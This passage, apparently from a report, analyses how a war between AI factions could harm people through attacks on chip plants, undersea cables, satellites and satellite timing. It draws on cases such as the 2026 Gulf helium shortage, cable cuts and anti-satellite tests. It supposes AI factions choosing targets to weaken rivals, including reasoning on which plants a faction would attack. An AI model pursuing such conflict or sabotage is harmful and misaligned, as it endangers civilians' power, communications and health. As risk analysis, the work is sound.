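Factories can also compete with people for scarce supplies. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating tens of thousands of acres of farmland, partly to save water for industry, and compensated the farmers. A faction that wanted to protect its chip supply might do the same without compensating them.

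Production of the newest chips is extremely concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to Klingler-Vidra's *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (2026). It also does most of the advanced packaging for AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. Epoch AI expects this memory to remain scarce through 2027, so if one company's production were lost, the other two would have little spare capacity to replace it.

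Chip production as a whole is more widely spread than production of the newest AI chips. Taiwan has 18 percent of the world's wafer production, South Korea and Japan 17 percent each, the United States 10 percent and the European Union 8 percent (Evertiq, 2025). Losing Taiwan would remove nearly all of the newest AI chips but less than a fifth of total capacity. The lost capacity would still include many chips that no other plant is ready to make.

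Governments are trying to move some advanced chip production out of Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant began mass-producing 4-nanometer chips in early 2025, and the company has committed $165 billion to expanding the site to six chip plants and two packaging plants (The Hilltop, 2026). Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries under a trade agreement signed in January 2026 (Stimson Center, *All-In on AI*). Most of this capacity has not been built yet, so it would not help much in a war that started soon.

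### Helium and fuel in the 2026 Gulf war

The Gulf war disrupted the supply of helium, which chipmakers use to control the temperature of wafers while etching circuits into them. About a third of the world's commercial helium came from Qatar, which extracts it from natural gas. Iranian strikes hit the country's main gas complex on February 28, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, and the operator stopped all production there two days later.

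Other countries could not quickly fill the gap. Qatar produced 63 million of the roughly 185 million cubic meters of helium produced worldwide in 2025, according to US Geological Survey figures reproduced in Mexico Business News' *War in Iran Cuts Global Helium Supply, Hits Chip Production*. The remaining producers would have had to increase their output by about half to replace it. About 200 of the special containers that carry helium were also stuck in the Strait of Hormuz. An industry consultant quoted in Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* expected it to take months to move and refill them.

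By about the start of April, the helium shortage had reached chipmakers' supply chains, according to heise online's *Blocked Strait of Hormuz*. But TSMC had said in March that it did not expect a significant effect, and later sales of AI chips suggest it was right. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Given the 16-week lag, factories must have processed at least some of the wafers for those chips after the helium supply fell.

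One company's shipments cannot rule out losses elsewhere, but the chip industry evidently had enough stocks, recycling or money to get through the helium shortage. According to Entrepreneur, scarce helium goes to whoever pays most, and chipmakers can outbid other users. These include hospitals, which need liquid helium to cool the magnets in MRI scanners. Many scanners lose little helium in normal use, so a shortage would mainly delay repairs and new installations. Nobody appears to have documented harm to patients from missed scans.

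The war also cut off fuel. Scientific American reports that about a fifth of the world's oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran declared closed, and the complex that supplied the helium also exported liquefied natural gas. Taiwan generates nearly half its electricity from imported gas, some of it from Qatar. A long interruption could therefore cause power shortages on the public grid that supplies its chip plants, and the authorities would have to choose whether to ration electricity to factories or homes.

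### The car-chip shortages of 2021 and 2025

Shortages of mature-node chips have already stopped production in other industries. Carmakers canceled chip orders when the pandemic cut sales in 2020, and chipmakers sold the capacity to electronics companies. Demand for cars then recovered faster than expected. The Texas freeze made the shortage worse, as did a March 2021 fire at a Japanese plant owned by Renesas, a leading maker of car chips.

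In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners forecast that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year because of the chip shortage, close to a tenth of normal output. The US Commerce Department found that the typical buyer's stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. Renesas restored its plant to full capacity in about three months, but the shortage lasted much longer.

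The dispute over Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, involved even simpler parts. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a Cold War law to take control of the company from its Chinese owner, Wingtech. China responded in October by restricting exports of the chips Nexperia finishes there. *Nexperia, the new crisis looming for Europe's carmakers* (Pris and Lacour, 2025) explains that many of these chips are diodes, which let current flow in only one direction.

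Nexperia had only about 5 percent of the market for such car parts by revenue. Yet a car built in Europe may contain up to 600 of its components, according to S&P Global Mobility, which expected most suppliers' stocks to run out by the end of October. The dispute disrupted car production around the world that month. Honda stopped work at several plants in Japan in early January and extended stoppages at three in China (Car Dealership Guy, 2025, 2026).

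Companies found ways around the restrictions. Some bought wafers directly from Nexperia's European plants and shipped them through Hong Kong to China for assembly, and Nexperia's Chinese branch found local wafer suppliers. In March 2026 China warned that the conflict could cause another global chip shortage, according to Reuters' *China Warns Auto Industry of Chip Shortages on Renewed Nexperia Dispute* (2026).

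Neither shortage closely resembles the one an attack would cause. In both cases nearly every factory was still standing and the owners wanted to sell. In a war between AI factions, production might stay down for years, and an enemy could also attack the ships and ports that made the workarounds possible.

### Medical devices, grid equipment and deaths

The 2021 chip shortage delayed some medical equipment. ResMed, an American maker of breathing machines for sleep apnea, could not meet demand after its competitor Philips recalled millions of similar devices. ResMed's chief executive said a lack of chips was holding back production and asked chipmakers to put medical devices ahead of phones and cars. The recall also caused much of the backlog.

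Utilities also faced delays, and Itron, a large American maker of electricity and water meters, told investors in 2021 and 2022 that component shortages were limiting its deliveries. A late meter is an inconvenience because the old one usually keeps working. Utilities also waited a long time for transformers, but chips were not the main cause.

No published study appears to link a death to either shortage, but this is weak evidence that nobody died. A chip shortage spreads its effects over many months and countries, so any deaths would be even harder to detect than those from a blackout.

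Attacks on chip factories would probably be more dangerous in a war that also damaged power grids. In peacetime, most new control equipment replaces something that still works or adds capacity. After attacks on substations, utilities might need thousands of replacement controllers at once, and a shortage of cheap chips could keep the power off even where crews had a transformer ready to install. The US government found in January 2026 that chips underpin all 16 of the country's critical infrastructure sectors, although the country makes only a small portion of the chips it uses, according to a summary by Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

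### The cost of losing Taiwan's output

Estimates of the damage from losing Taiwan's chips count economic losses rather than deaths. A 2022 report commissioned by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, estimated that a blockade of Taiwan could reduce US economic output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent. Finviz cites these figures from The New York Times. Losses of that size would be worse than the 2008 recession. But the industry was seeking government money for American plants in 2022, which gave it a reason to stress the danger.

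In a 2021 study, the same association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that losing Taiwan's contract chip factories for a year would cost electronics makers about $490 billion in revenue. If the loss were permanent, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to build enough capacity to replace them. Both figures predate the AI boom, so the cost today would probably be higher.

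Nobody can reliably estimate how many deaths these economic losses would cause. A recession puts people out of work and may eventually shorten some lives, but it doesn't cut off heat and water to homes. An 11 percent fall in economic output would hurt many more people than a regional blackout but might kill far fewer in the first month.

### Which plants would a faction attack?

| | Leading-edge plants | Mature-node plants |
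|---|---|---|
| Harm to a rival AI | Growth stops, then capacity slowly shrinks | Small at first, but some servers and spare parts become hard to get |
| Harm to people | Scarcer phones and computers, large economic losses | Fewer cars, delays to medical and grid equipment |
| Time before harm appears | About four months for AI chip deliveries, years for existing capacity | Weeks for carmakers, often longer for hospitals and utilities |
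| Ease of substitution | Very hard, because one company makes nearly all the chips | Varies, from weeks of rerouting to many months of redesign and testing |

A faction that closed leading-edge plants could lose its own future chips, but it might still gain if it was ahead in compute. Suppose faction A has 100 units of compute and doubles its stock every year, while faction B has 50 and doubles every six months. After a year each would have 200. If all deliveries stopped today, A would keep its two-to-one lead for as long as both sides' chips lasted.

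Mature-node plants offer an attacker much less than leading-edge plants do. They are numerous, their products reach a rival's servers only indirectly, and carmakers would notice a loss first. They are more likely to be stopped by an attack on something they share with leading-edge plants than by a direct attack. Bombing Taiwan's grid or closing its ports to cut off its AI chips would also stop its production of older chips, and would leave people there short of power and fuel long before any rival data center ran out of processors.

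## Undersea cables and communications satellites

Even with enough electricity and chips, a faction with several data centers would need links between them. Links between continents run almost entirely through undersea cables, which also carry people's calls, payments and medical records. Cutting a cable does not stop the computers at either end, so a rival would do it mainly to keep the faction's data centers from working together.

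### What a faction would send between its sites

Messages between copies of a model need very little capacity. Moving a model to a new site needs more, and training one model across several sites can need an enormous amount.

The table assumes a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in two bytes, which makes a file of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The table also assumes that each training step takes 20 seconds and produces an update as large as the file.

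| Task | 1 terabit a second | 2.2 gigabits a second | 20 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a 1,000-word message | Instant | Instant | Instant |
| Copy the model to another site | 16 seconds | 2 hours | 9 days |
| Train together, sharing every update | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Train together, sharing once every 500 steps (about 2.8 hours) | Possible | Just possible | Impossible |

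The fastest of the three speeds, a terabit a second, is a small part of a modern cable's capacity. The middle speed matches a backup link that served a Taiwanese island group in 2023, and the slowest is roughly what one ordinary satellite dish can send. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method for sharing updates only every 500 training steps. It worked about as well as constant sharing, though they tested it on models far smaller than today's.

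Losing its undersea cables would therefore stop a faction from training one model at data centers on both sides of an ocean, but its copies could still coordinate almost as well. A faction that trained each model at a single site would lose little. A rival might cut the cables to trap a model in one country before destroying the data centers there, but a well-prepared faction would already have copies elsewhere. Losing the cables would do more damage to a faction that earned its money by answering requests from overseas.

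### How data crosses an ocean

Undersea cables are usually no thicker than a garden hose. Lasers send pulses of light through the glass fibers inside them, and devices on the seabed strengthen the signal. These cables carry more than 99 percent of international data traffic, according to *Volcanic eruptions and the global subsea telecommunications network* (Clare, Yeo and colleagues, 2025).

When a cable breaks, operators reroute its traffic. Suppose five equal cables each run at 60 percent of capacity. If one or two fail, the others can carry everything, but if three fail, the remaining two can't carry a third of the traffic. Detours also add delay. Light travels about 200,000 kilometers a second in glass, so a route that is 10,000 kilometers longer adds a tenth of a second to each round trip. People might notice that in a video call but not in an email.

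The world's undersea cables have 150 to 200 faults a year. Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause 70 to 80 percent of them, according to Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. The law firm Steptoe cites an industry estimate that about 1 percent are intentional. The true share could be higher, because investigators often cannot establish whether a ship's crew damaged a cable on purpose.

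Frequent cable accidents could also mislead AI factions. At 200 faults a year, there is about an 80 percent chance that a cable will fail somewhere during any three-day crisis. Most such faults would not affect either side, but a faction that lost a link might mistake damage from a ship's anchor for an attack.

### Repairing cables in a war zone

To repair a cable, a ship finds the break, lifts the damaged section, splices in a new piece, tests the repair and lowers the cable again. The ship may have to hold its position for days, and a government can take a month or more to let it into territorial waters. About 22 ships in the world can do this work, according to *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026).

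Cable repair ships average fewer than ten repairs each in an ordinary year, which the fleet can manage. Several faults at once can use up the spare capacity on other cables and create a queue for ships. After five of Vietnam's international cables failed in early 2023, full restoration took nine months.

War makes most of the repair process harder. A repair ship is vulnerable while stationary, insurance may be expensive or unavailable, and the ship's owner may side with the enemy. Nikolich and Gallo point out that a Chinese-controlled company carries out some of the repairs in the Pacific and could refuse to sail in a war over Taiwan. *Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) reported that only one of the five ships run by the company responsible for Gulf repairs was inside the Gulf in March 2026.

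### Cable failures compared

| Case | Cause | Capacity lost | Effect on people | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonga, January 2022 | Volcanic eruption | All cable links abroad and to the northern islands | Money from abroad stopped, outer islands out of contact | 5 weeks for the international cable, 18 months for the domestic one |
| Matsu Islands, February 2023 | Two Chinese ships, intent disputed | About three-quarters, after backup | Very slow messages, trouble with bookings and bills | 50 days for the first cable |
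| Red Sea, early 2024 | Anchor of a ship damaged in an attack | Three cables | Poorer connections across several regions | 6 months |
| Baltic Sea, late 2024 | Ships' anchors, intent disputed | Six data cables in two incidents | Few, because traffic moved to other routes | About two weeks or less for data cables |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | Probably an anchor, but disputed | Four cables | Slower internet in South Asia and the Gulf | 5 months for three cables, longer for the fourth |
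| Australia, August 2026 | Unknown, sabotage suspected | Two of 16 cables | Unknown | Unknown |

Debris from a volcanic eruption in Tonga raced along the seabed and broke the country's only international cable, as well as the domestic cable to its northern islands. Money sent home from abroad, Tonga's main source of income, stopped arriving. Satellite links began working five days later, with less than 1 percent of normal capacity.

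The owner had to borrow spare lengths from three other companies to mend the international cable, which left too little for the domestic cable. The final repair took eight days, but people on the northern islands waited 18 months for it, largely because a factory had to make new cable and ships had to deliver it.

The tsunami that followed the eruption had also destroyed homes on the outer islands, and officials in the capital did not know what help people there needed. *Tonga national emergency medical team response* (Sifa, Fusi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a medical team sailed out to find out. On one island, where the wave had destroyed every building, people signaled to the ship with a mirror. The team could report to the health ministry only through a daily satellite phone call. Few people were injured, but if the wave had injured more, some might have died because of the delay.

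A Chinese fishing boat broke one of the two undersea cables serving Taiwan's Matsu Islands on February 2, 2023, and hardly anyone there noticed. Six days later, a Chinese cargo ship's anchor broke the other. The islands then relied on a microwave radio link to Taiwan's main island, which provided 2.2 gigabits a second, compared with the 8 to 9 that the 13,000 residents normally used. Hospitals and government offices had priority, and for everyone else, sending a text message could take 15 to 20 minutes, a resident wrote in The Diplomat (2023).

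In March, engineers raised the link's capacity by about 70 percent, to 3.8 gigabits, and the wait for a text fell to about a minute. The increase made such a difference because messages queue up whenever people send more than a link can carry.

Both Matsu cables failed again in early 2025. By then the microwave link could carry 12.6 gigabits a second, more than the islands' peak demand of 9.5, according to *Taiwan-Matsu Subsea Cable No.2 Completely Broken*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. The ministry said residents could still use cash machines, bank cards and online banking. A similar double failure two years earlier had halted much of the local economy.

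### Accident or sabotage?

Officials blamed wear for the 2025 cable failures on Matsu. Taiwanese authorities linked the 2023 cuts there to Chinese ships, but public evidence does not show that Beijing ordered them (Tong 2026, *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan*). In later cases elsewhere around Taiwan, a court sentenced one ship's captain to three years in prison, and prosecutors decided not to charge another.

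The Baltic cases are similarly uncertain. In November 2024, a Chinese cargo ship apparently dragged its anchor across two data cables, but Swedish investigators could not determine whether the crew did it on purpose. On Christmas Day, the tanker Eagle S, coming from a Russian port, damaged four data cables and a power cable between Finland and Estonia. The power cable was out of service for almost six months, but this caused no blackout. The tanker's officers said the damage was an accident. A Finnish court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, but Tong reports that an appeals court has revived it.

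Crews mended the Baltic data cables within about two weeks, while repairs in the Red Sea took months. In 2024 Yemen's Houthi rebels attacked a cargo ship there. The ship dragged its anchor for two weeks before it sank, and the anchor broke three cables. Companies and governments then spent months working out whether repair crews could enter the area safely and legally. A war between AI factions could also break cables that neither side was targeting.

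Four more Red Sea cables failed in September 2025. Tom's Hardware, citing the Associated Press, reports that experts had concluded that a ship's anchor was the cause. Yemen's government linked the damage to Houthi attacks on shipping, according to Riviera, but the Houthis denied involvement.

In August 2026, two of Australia's 16 undersea internet cables were damaged on the same day. *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that sabotage was the investigators' working assumption. Two unrelated faults on one day would be an odd coincidence, but a single careless ship can break several cables.

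In October 2026, two senior security officials said Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the United States and Israel resumed the war, and one said Iran would also try to prevent repairs, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). The next month, Ynet's *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026) described at least four ships slowing or circling near cables. This behavior is suspicious but doesn't prove that the ships were preparing an attack.

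The effects of an Iranian attack would probably be regional. Less than 1 percent of international bandwidth passes through the Strait of Hormuz. The Gulf states also have connections over land, but Mauldin doubts these could carry all their traffic. Estimates of the Red Sea's share vary widely. Steptoe says 17 percent of global data traffic passes through the sea's southern entrance, while Mauldin puts the sea's share of international demand at about 3 percent. Mauldin's figure is probably more reliable, because he works at TeleGeography, a research firm that itself tracks cable capacity.

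### The Viasat attack

On February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack disrupted a satellite internet network belonging to the American company Viasat. According to Raju and Saalman's *Space attacks and cyberattacks in Ukraine*, the attackers almost certainly wanted to disrupt the Ukrainian military's communications. A Ukrainian official said the attack had partly succeeded. Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia, which did not claim responsibility.

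Civilians far from the war used the same network, and the attack cut service to tens of thousands of customers elsewhere in Europe and disrupted emergency services in France. The German manufacturer Enercon lost remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, mostly in Germany, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon took nearly eight weeks to reconnect 95 percent of them, partly because many wind farms had no backup link.

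The turbines kept generating electricity automatically, and grid operators could still control them through other channels. Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability, according to Power Technology. If the turbines had been designed to shut down when they lost contact, the grid would have lost about 2.5 gigawatts at once, assuming they were running at a quarter of full output.

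An AI faction might rent communications from a company that also serves ambulances and power stations, so an attack on that company could affect them all. People would be safer if ambulances and power stations had a second link and equipment that could keep running if both links failed.

### How far satellites can replace cables

A modern ocean cable can carry 100 terabits a second or more. An ordinary satellite dish might receive 200 megabits a second, so matching one cable would take 500,000 dishes at full speed. The actual number would be higher, because dishes in the same area share the capacity of the satellites overhead.

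Taiwan relies on 14 international cables for most of its data. In 2023 it planned to install 700 satellite ground stations for emergencies. If each handled 200 megabits a second, together they would provide 140 gigabits a second, about 0.14 percent of the capacity of one modern cable.

Satellite services often depend on cables too, because ground stations use them to pass data on. A station on Norway's Svalbard islands serves Europe, the United States and Japan, and two undersea cables link the islands to the mainland. In spring 2026, Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert Russian exercise that simulated an attack on those cables, according to Nikolich and Gallo. A faction could also attack the satellites themselves.

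Essential services, however, need little capacity. Suppose people in a small country make a million card payments a day and each requires 10 kilobytes of data. That averages less than one megabit a second, which a single satellite dish could carry. The banks would have to set up the connection in advance, and someone would have to keep videos and software updates off it.

### Which services fail first

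In a country with one or two cables, cable damage can cut off foreign payments, online bookings and remote medical advice within minutes. This can happen on a mainland as well as on islands. Syria's state telecom operator reported severe disruption across the country after a single international cable was damaged, and it blamed sabotage, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

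In a well-connected country, video calls and foreign cloud services would slow down first. Local phone calls and card payments should continue as long as the computers that run them are in the country. A hospital that keeps its patient records on foreign servers could have problems much sooner than one that keeps them in the country.

Accounts of these cable failures do not attribute any deaths to the loss of communications. Ventilators, heaters and water pumps can work without the internet, so a cable cut is usually far less dangerous than a power cut. A cable cut is more dangerous when people need help with another emergency, as they did in Tonga. A country that lost its cables and its grid in the same war would struggle to tell foreign suppliers which transformers it needed.

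## Anti-satellite attacks, debris and satellite timing

A faction that lost its undersea cables might fall back on satellites, which would give its rival a reason to attack those too. Satellites also broadcast the precise time that phone networks, banks and power grids use. The harm to other people would depend on whether an attack blocked a signal, disabled a satellite or broke one apart.

### Jamming, disabling and destroying

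| Attack | Is the harm reversible? | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming or spoofing a signal | Yes, soon after the transmitter stops | People nearby who use the same signal |
| Disabling a satellite | Sometimes after a cyberattack, rarely after physical damage | All its customers, and other satellites if it can no longer steer |
| Breaking a satellite apart | No | All its customers, and every satellite that crosses the debris |

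Jamming drowns out a signal with radio noise, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. Russia, Iran and others already do both on a large scale, according to CSIS's *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*. Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026) reports that jamming of communications satellites is increasing too.

A disabled satellite keeps circling the Earth but may be unable to avoid hitting others. A nuclear explosion in orbit could disable many satellites at once. In 1962, an American nuclear test put out some of Oahu's streetlights. It also left a belt of radiation that ruined several satellites over the following months, including Britain's first. Russia has been working on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, according to the Secure World Foundation's *2025 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2025).

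Debris does the most lasting harm to bystanders because nobody can retrieve it. Lawler (2026) explains in *A new CRASH Clock measures the chance of satellite collisions* that a fragment the size of a hockey puck hitting a satellite at 10 kilometers a second releases as much energy as two kilograms of TNT.

### How a debris cascade works

Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978) warned in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* that colliding satellites would produce fragments, which would cause more collisions and create a growing belt of debris around the Earth. This debris cascade is often called the Kessler syndrome.

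The risk to one satellite is roughly

collisions per second = density of objects × cross-section × relative speed.

The cross-section times the speed gives the volume the satellite sweeps through each second. Multiplying that volume by the density of objects gives the expected number of collisions per second.

Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, provide numbers for the crowded band about 550 kilometers up, where many of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites fly. The band holds about two satellites per 10 million cubic kilometers, and they meet at about 10 kilometers a second. The cross-section is 300 square meters, or 0.0003 square kilometers, which counts any pass within about 10 meters as a collision. The rate for each satellite is then

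0.0000002 × 0.0003 × 10 = 0.0000000006 collisions per second,

or about one every 53 years.

At this density, a band 30 kilometers thick holds about 3,600 satellites. About 68 satellites would be involved in collisions each year, two in each collision, which makes about 34 collisions a year, or one every 11 days. If the density doubled, there would be twice as many satellites and each would collide twice as often, so collisions would happen four times as often, or about every 2.7 days.

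These rates assume that nobody steers the satellites, but operators do. According to Lawler, no two satellites have collided since 2009.

Whether collisions turn into a cascade depends on how long the fragments stay up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a destroyed satellite leaves 100 dangerous fragments and that each has a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of destroying another satellite. Together they would destroy one satellite every 20 years on average. At low altitudes, thin air slows fragments until they fall. If that took five years, the fragments would cause only a quarter of a collision on average, and the process would die out. If they stayed up for a century, they would cause five collisions on average, each leaving 100 more fragments. The amount of debris would keep growing, but the growth would take decades.

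Real cascades would be similarly slow. In *The Kessler Syndrome* (2010), Kessler, Johnson and colleagues estimated that, with the number of objects then in orbit, even a significant change in small debris would take decades. They complained that popular accounts show debris cutting the Earth off from space almost at once. They also concluded that an anti-satellite test cannot make a stable orbit unstable. A test only speeds up debris growth that would happen anyway, because the long-run amount of debris depends on how many intact satellites and rockets share the orbit.

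Those conclusions may be too reassuring now. According to the same paper, a rapid expansion in low orbit could make a cascade much faster, and Lawler says there are nearly 20 times as many satellites as in 2009. She cites a newer analysis by Hugh Lewis and Kessler, which found that the band near 550 kilometers is now crowded enough for runaway growth in debris. A war could also skip the slow early stage, in which debris builds up through accidents, if a faction deliberately broke up hundreds of satellites in a week.

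### The Chinese and Russian tests

On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of about 865 kilometers. The test produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. The air at that height is so thin that many of them will stay in orbit for decades. Thiele and colleagues list the test as a major source of the peak in tracked debris at around 800 kilometers.

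Russia destroyed a defunct Soviet satellite on November 15, 2021, at an altitude of about 480 kilometers. American trackers initially counted more than 1,500 pieces of debris. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, took shelter in their capsules in case a fragment hit the station. Most of the tracked debris fell back within a few years because the satellite's orbit was so low.

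The United States and India have carried out such tests too. The Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 6,904 cataloged pieces from all four countries' tests, of which 2,773 are still in orbit. A year earlier, the foundation counted 6,851 pieces, with 2,920 in orbit. About 200 pieces therefore fell out of orbit in that year. At that rate the rest would be gone in about 14 years, but it will probably slow because the lowest pieces fall first.

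Trackers would not immediately know where the new debris was. Lawler says it typically takes about 100 days to catalog half of the debris from a collision. During a war, operators might be steering satellites among fragments that nobody had yet mapped.

### The CRASH Clock

Starlink satellites already make frequent maneuvers to avoid collisions, more than 355,000 in a year, according to Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

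Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH Clock to measure how much safety in low orbit depends on satellites maneuvering. It estimates the average time until two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite stopped maneuvering. The estimate was 164 days at the start of 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. Because collisions would happen at random, an average wait of 2.5 days means a 33 percent chance of at least one in the first day.

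The researchers have revised their method since they released the clock in December 2025. The original version gave 2.8 days for June 2025 and, according to Gizmodo, 121 days for 2018. Aaron Boley, one of the researchers, admitted in Live Science's *Orbiting satellites could start crashing into one another* that the first estimate had been somewhat too short. By the current method, the time fell by almost half between June 2025 and March 2026, to the 3.0 days given by the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock*. Comparing that figure with the original 2.8 days would hide the fall.

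The clock also depends on how close two objects must come to count as a near-collision. Thiele and colleagues chose 10 meters for two satellites because a modern satellite can be about 30 meters long and might be tumbling. With a threshold of 4.8 meters, which is closer to the average satellite size, the June 2025 value would be 23 days instead of 5.5. The downward trend is therefore more reliable than any single value.

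The clock estimates the time until the first possible collision, so a short time does not mean that a cascade is near. Thiele and colleagues compare a major collision to a large oil spill, with satellites still working afterward but at greater risk. The clock leaves out more than a million dangerous fragments too small to track, so the first damaging impact could come sooner than the clock's estimate.

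The clock would apply fully only if all satellites lost control at once. Lawler suggests that an extreme solar storm, a bad software update or a cyberattack could cause widespread failures. War between AI factions could also make steering less reliable without disabling any satellites, because operators avoid collisions partly by sharing their plans. Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* that SpaceX's latest proposal for preventing collisions depends on cooperation from its rivals.

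### Why navigation satellites would survive

GPS satellites orbit at about 20,200 kilometers, roughly ten times the altitude of the top of low Earth orbit. Most fragments from a collision stay near the altitude where it happened, so a chain of collisions in low Earth orbit would barely affect GPS satellites. Replacement satellites would have to pass through the debris, but they would spend little time in it.

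A direct attack on navigation satellites could do longer-lasting damage. Kessler and colleagues point out that practically nothing removes debris from such high orbits. But the satellites are much farther apart than those in low orbit, so further collisions should be rare.

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts. Jamming their signals is easier than destroying the satellites, because the signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. Small-scale jamming is also common. *The economic impact on the UK of a disruption to GNSS* (Flytkjær and Sabri, 2023) reports that a detector at the London Stock Exchange recorded more than 1,000 bursts of at least 30 seconds in the year to March 2016. The longest lasted 42 minutes, and trading continued.

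Destroying satellites one by one disrupts navigation more easily than timing. A moving receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to work out its latitude, longitude, altitude and the error in its own clock. A receiver fixed to a phone mast has a known position, so it can get the time from a single satellite. Jamming, however, can block all the signals at once.

### How services use satellite time

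Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and broadcasts the time. A receiver can use this signal to correct a much cheaper clock, so its owner does not need to buy an atomic one.

| User | What it needs the time for | Without satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Phone networks | Stopping neighboring masts from interfering with one another | Backup clocks or time sent over cables |
| Power grids | Comparing measurements from distant places and finding faults | Generators keep running, but operators know less |
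| Finance | Recording the order of trades | Backup clocks for 30 to 45 days at most large firms |
| Emergency services | Coordinating radios, as well as locating callers and vehicles | Slower dispatch, effects on radios uncertain |

Losing satellite time would not by itself stop the power supply, because generators on a grid stay in step through the alternating current they share. But operators use satellite time to synchronize the measurements that show how distant parts of the grid are behaving, and losing those measurements would matter more if an enemy had already damaged the grid.

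How long a backup clock remains useful depends on how much error its user can accept. High-frequency traders in Europe must record the time of their trades to within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second). Suppose a clock drifts by that much in 30 days, or about 3.3 microseconds a day. Many 5G phone masts have to stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time, so the same clock would keep them within that limit for only about half a day. Phone companies that also send time over fiber cables could continue for much longer.

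In January 2016, a mistake by GPS operators made some satellites broadcast a time that was wrong by 13 microseconds. Even this small error set off alarms in telephone networks for about half a day and disrupted some of the BBC's digital radio broadcasts.

In 2019 the counter that GPS uses to number weeks reset to zero. Engineers had long known this would happen, but New York City's wireless network still crashed and lost contact with traffic lights at 12,389 intersections. According to Flytkjær and Sabri, the city could not tell whether a light had failed unless somebody reported it.

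### Backups on the ground

The best-known alternative is eLoran, a modern version of the radio system that ships used before GPS. Its ground stations send powerful low-frequency signals that are much harder to jam than signals from space. A British study in 2017 put the cost of three masts at about £50 million over 15 years, according to *$1.32B/day Damage w/o GNSS* (2017) from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS. The United States switched off its older Loran transmitters in 2010.

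GeoConnexion lists other options from the same study, including local radio systems and internet time servers. Internet servers are accurate enough for most office computers but usually not for phone masts. The study also recommended a service called Satelles, which relied on satellites in low orbit. Satelles would be a useful backup if someone jammed GPS, but a debris cascade could destroy its satellites while leaving GPS intact.

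Flytkjær and Sabri estimate that suitable backups could almost halve Britain's losses from a week without satellite navigation. Backups would also make an attack less rewarding, as spare capacity does on a power grid.

### The US and British cost estimates

The usually quoted estimate of US losses from a satellite navigation outage, $1 billion a day, comes from *Economic Benefits of the Global Positioning System (GPS)* (O'Connor, Gallaher and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US government. The researchers interviewed almost 200 experts, polled surveyors and smartphone users, and estimated losses for ten industries, assuming that all navigation satellite systems would fail for 30 days. A billion dollars was just under 2 percent of daily US output.

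The average doesn't show how the effects would change over time. Drivers and ships would lose navigation immediately, while users of satellite time would have problems later, as their clocks drifted. The total could be up to 50 percent higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS to plant crops.

O'Connor and colleagues consider their estimate too low. They set out to measure the benefits of GPS over older technology, so they left out industries that could have managed with something else. Some of those industries have since come to depend on GPS and would suffer if it failed. The researchers added one of them, shipping, only after the government provided more money.

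Flytkjær and Sabri later estimated Britain's losses at £1.42 billion for one day and £7.64 billion for seven. The seven-day figure averages about £1.1 billion a day, nearly a fifth of Britain's daily output at the time. The British and American studies count different things, so the tenfold gap relative to output is unlikely to mean that Britain depends that much more heavily on satellites. Almost half of the British total comes from slower emergency services, including a money value for deaths and injuries.

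Most of the British losses come from navigation and location. The study counts no losses for finance or mobile networks over seven days and does not estimate them for energy. The absence of losses for mobile networks is largely an assumption, based on the 2017 study's finding that they could withstand a five-day outage. The total is therefore a poor guide to the cost of losing satellite time alone.

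### Does losing satellite time kill people?

There is very little direct evidence. Flytkjær and Sabri expect emergency operators to take longer to locate callers, and assume that 3 percent of calls, or about 19,000 in a week, would go unanswered as a result. They also assume that ambulances would take four minutes longer to arrive. Neither figure comes from a real outage.

The study values the unanswered calls at £1.46 billion, or about £77,000 each, using an average cost for road casualties. This probably overstates the harm, because many emergency calls are accidental or about minor problems, and some callers would get through on another try. A four-minute delay could still kill someone in cardiac arrest, whose chance of survival falls with every minute without treatment.

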